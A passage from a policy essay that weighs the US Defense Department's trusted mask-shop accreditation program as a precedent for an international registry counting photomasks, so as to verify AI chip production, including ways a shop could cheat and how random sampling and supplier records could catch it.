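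Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of account. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes how states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and how inspectors check those declarations with measurements, surveillance and visits. The method works for masks only if inspectors can check each term in the account without relying on the mask shop.

A dishonest shop could make its account balance in several ways. It could report 85 scrapped masks instead of 55, so inspectors would need to see the scrapped plates before the shop destroyed them. It could also buy 30 blanks without recording them. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the shop's figure with the blank makers' sales records, which is practical as long as a few suppliers serve most of the market. If the shop strips and reuses old plates, it would have to record each one as a new blank. Masks returned for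 cleaning need a separate account, or the shop will appear to have shipped them twice.

The balance also does nothing about false descriptions. If the 30 masks for the secret AI chip are among the 1,000 that the shop reports, no plates are missing. Inspectors have to examine some of the patterns, and they can choose masks at random. If each mask has a probability *p* of selection and a false set contains *n* masks, the chance of selecting at least one of them is:

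**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

Aarne and Petrie use this reasoning for finished chips. If inspectors examine one in every thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000. A mask set is much smaller, so at the same rate they would have only a 3 percent chance of selecting a mask from a false set of 30. Examining one mask in 20, or about 50 a month at this shop, would raise the chance to 79 percent. An inspector would still have to recognise the false description from a single layer, which will be easier for some layers than others.

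The 40 trusted masks pose the opposite problem for international inspectors. Some of them may be Secret, and the United States would not let a foreign inspector see their patterns. If the agreement exempted them, a government that wanted to cheat could classify its AI chip as a military secret and have the masks made in the trusted flow. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the same problem with sensitive computer clusters, and would vary the verification method with each site's importance to national security. For masks, inspectors could count classified plates in sealed boxes without seeing the patterns. The count would limit how many masks a state could hide this way, but 40 plates a month are enough for a complete AI chip.

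### The case for using the program as a model

The program is most useful as a precedent because it has put government oversight into working commercial mask shops. Photronics has operated under that oversight for about a decade, and a registry could cite its example if a company objected that no mask shop could operate under outside supervision.

The record supports this only for orders whose customers asked for supervision. DMEA has not published the results of any audit of a mask shop. The German certification of the Dresden mask shop is a stronger example of outside evaluation, but it did not test whether the shop had declared everything it made.

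The program offers weaker evidence that inspectors can check a company without exposing its designs. DMEA's staff work for the government that owns many of the secrets, so admitting them does not reveal those secrets to a rival. The Pentagon's pilot of production-data checks is a better test, because companies shared information that they normally keep to themselves. Even there, licences and confidentiality agreements hampered the work, although everyone involved was working for the same government. Coleman's panel also found that advanced factories protect their customers' designs so well that "malicious attackers would find almost everything else a softer target". Companies with that reputation would be reluctant to admit inspectors from a competitor's country.

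Participants in NIST's workshops suggested reducing the problem by having companies exchange information without exposing the data behind it. A mask registry could do the same for routine reports, which need an identifier, a hash, a destination and a few totals. Only the masks chosen for examination would require more.

The third argument, which the program also confirms, is that commercial and controlled work can share a site. This matters because no country would build separate mask shops just for registered AI chips. But the trusted flow separates a few orders from the rest, while a registry has to cover all orders in one account. The shop's existing systems for identifying masks and recording rejects would help with both, but someone would have to extend them to commercial customers who did not ask for supervision.

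Some of the program's less prominent rules may be more useful to a registry than its general approach. A registry would need to tie each approval to a site and an owner, as DMEA does. It would also need to track the equipment. Toppan planned to move the Burlington machines, and an inspector who had registered only that shop would have lost track of them when they left. Aarne and Petrie's idea of registering chipmaking machines would cover this if it included mask writers. So few companies make mask writers that most sales should be fairly easy to trace.

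### The case against

Critics of the comparison can make four points: the program is national, voluntary, small and behind the technical frontier.

The most serious objection is that the program is national. It has accepted foreign sites and a foreign-owned foundry, but the sites were in allied countries and the foundry had to follow American rules. DMEA has never had to convince a rival government that its findings were true, or investigate a supplier whose own government wanted the investigation to fail.

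Better record-keeping would not solve this, because a government can order a company to keep a false record. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft plan for checking how rival states use AI chips, leaves chip tracking out of its scope for a similar reason. It calls tracking a very important prior problem whose solutions are more political than technical. A registry could take procedures from the program for mask shops that intend to be honest, but for the others it would have to rely on foreign inspectors, records from suppliers in other countries, and intelligence.

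The program is voluntary for suppliers, as the objection says, and they can sell their operations, as IBM and GlobalFoundries did. That would matter less to a registry, which would need to know about a sale but not prevent it. A shop that stopped making masks would have nothing more to report.

There are other precedents for compulsory checks. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule applies to foundries whether or not they want military orders. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chip makers to identify their customers and submit chips to an outside laboratory for testing, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. These rules are also national, but they show that a government can impose detailed checks on the chip industry.

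The program handles so few of the world's chips that DMEA has never had to process nearly as many reports as a registry would receive. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a mask shop already records each mask in order to run its business, and computers can add up plates for a thousand customers as easily as for ten. But examining patterns and resolving discrepancies take more work as volume grows, and the program offers little guidance on either.

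A registry's inspectors could also begin by accounting only for the blanks for EUV masks, which differ from ordinary blanks. This would fit Ilhan and colleagues' advice to concentrate on the most critical products. But it would miss the masks for some advanced chips, because the Chinese foundry SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines.

A state could also build a secret mask shop, which a correct balance at a declared shop would not reveal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ways to look for hidden chip production, including satellite images, customs data, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers. DMEA has no equivalent task, because it examines companies that apply for accreditation and its rules don't forbid unaccredited mask shops.

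DMEA is not known to have accredited any process fine enough for most AI chips, and Coleman's panel doubted that the trusted flow's controls would suit the factories that make those chips. That is a strong objection to copying the trusted flow, but counting plates does not require people to watch each step, and a missing EUV blank is as easy to notice as a missing blank for an older process.

Photronics cannot yet make EUV masks without partners, so chip makers' own shops probably make most of the masks for advanced AI chips. A chip maker that makes its own masks writes both the shipping record and the receipt, so an auditor can't check them against another firm's records. Inspectors would have to count the masks as they pass from the mask shop to the factory.
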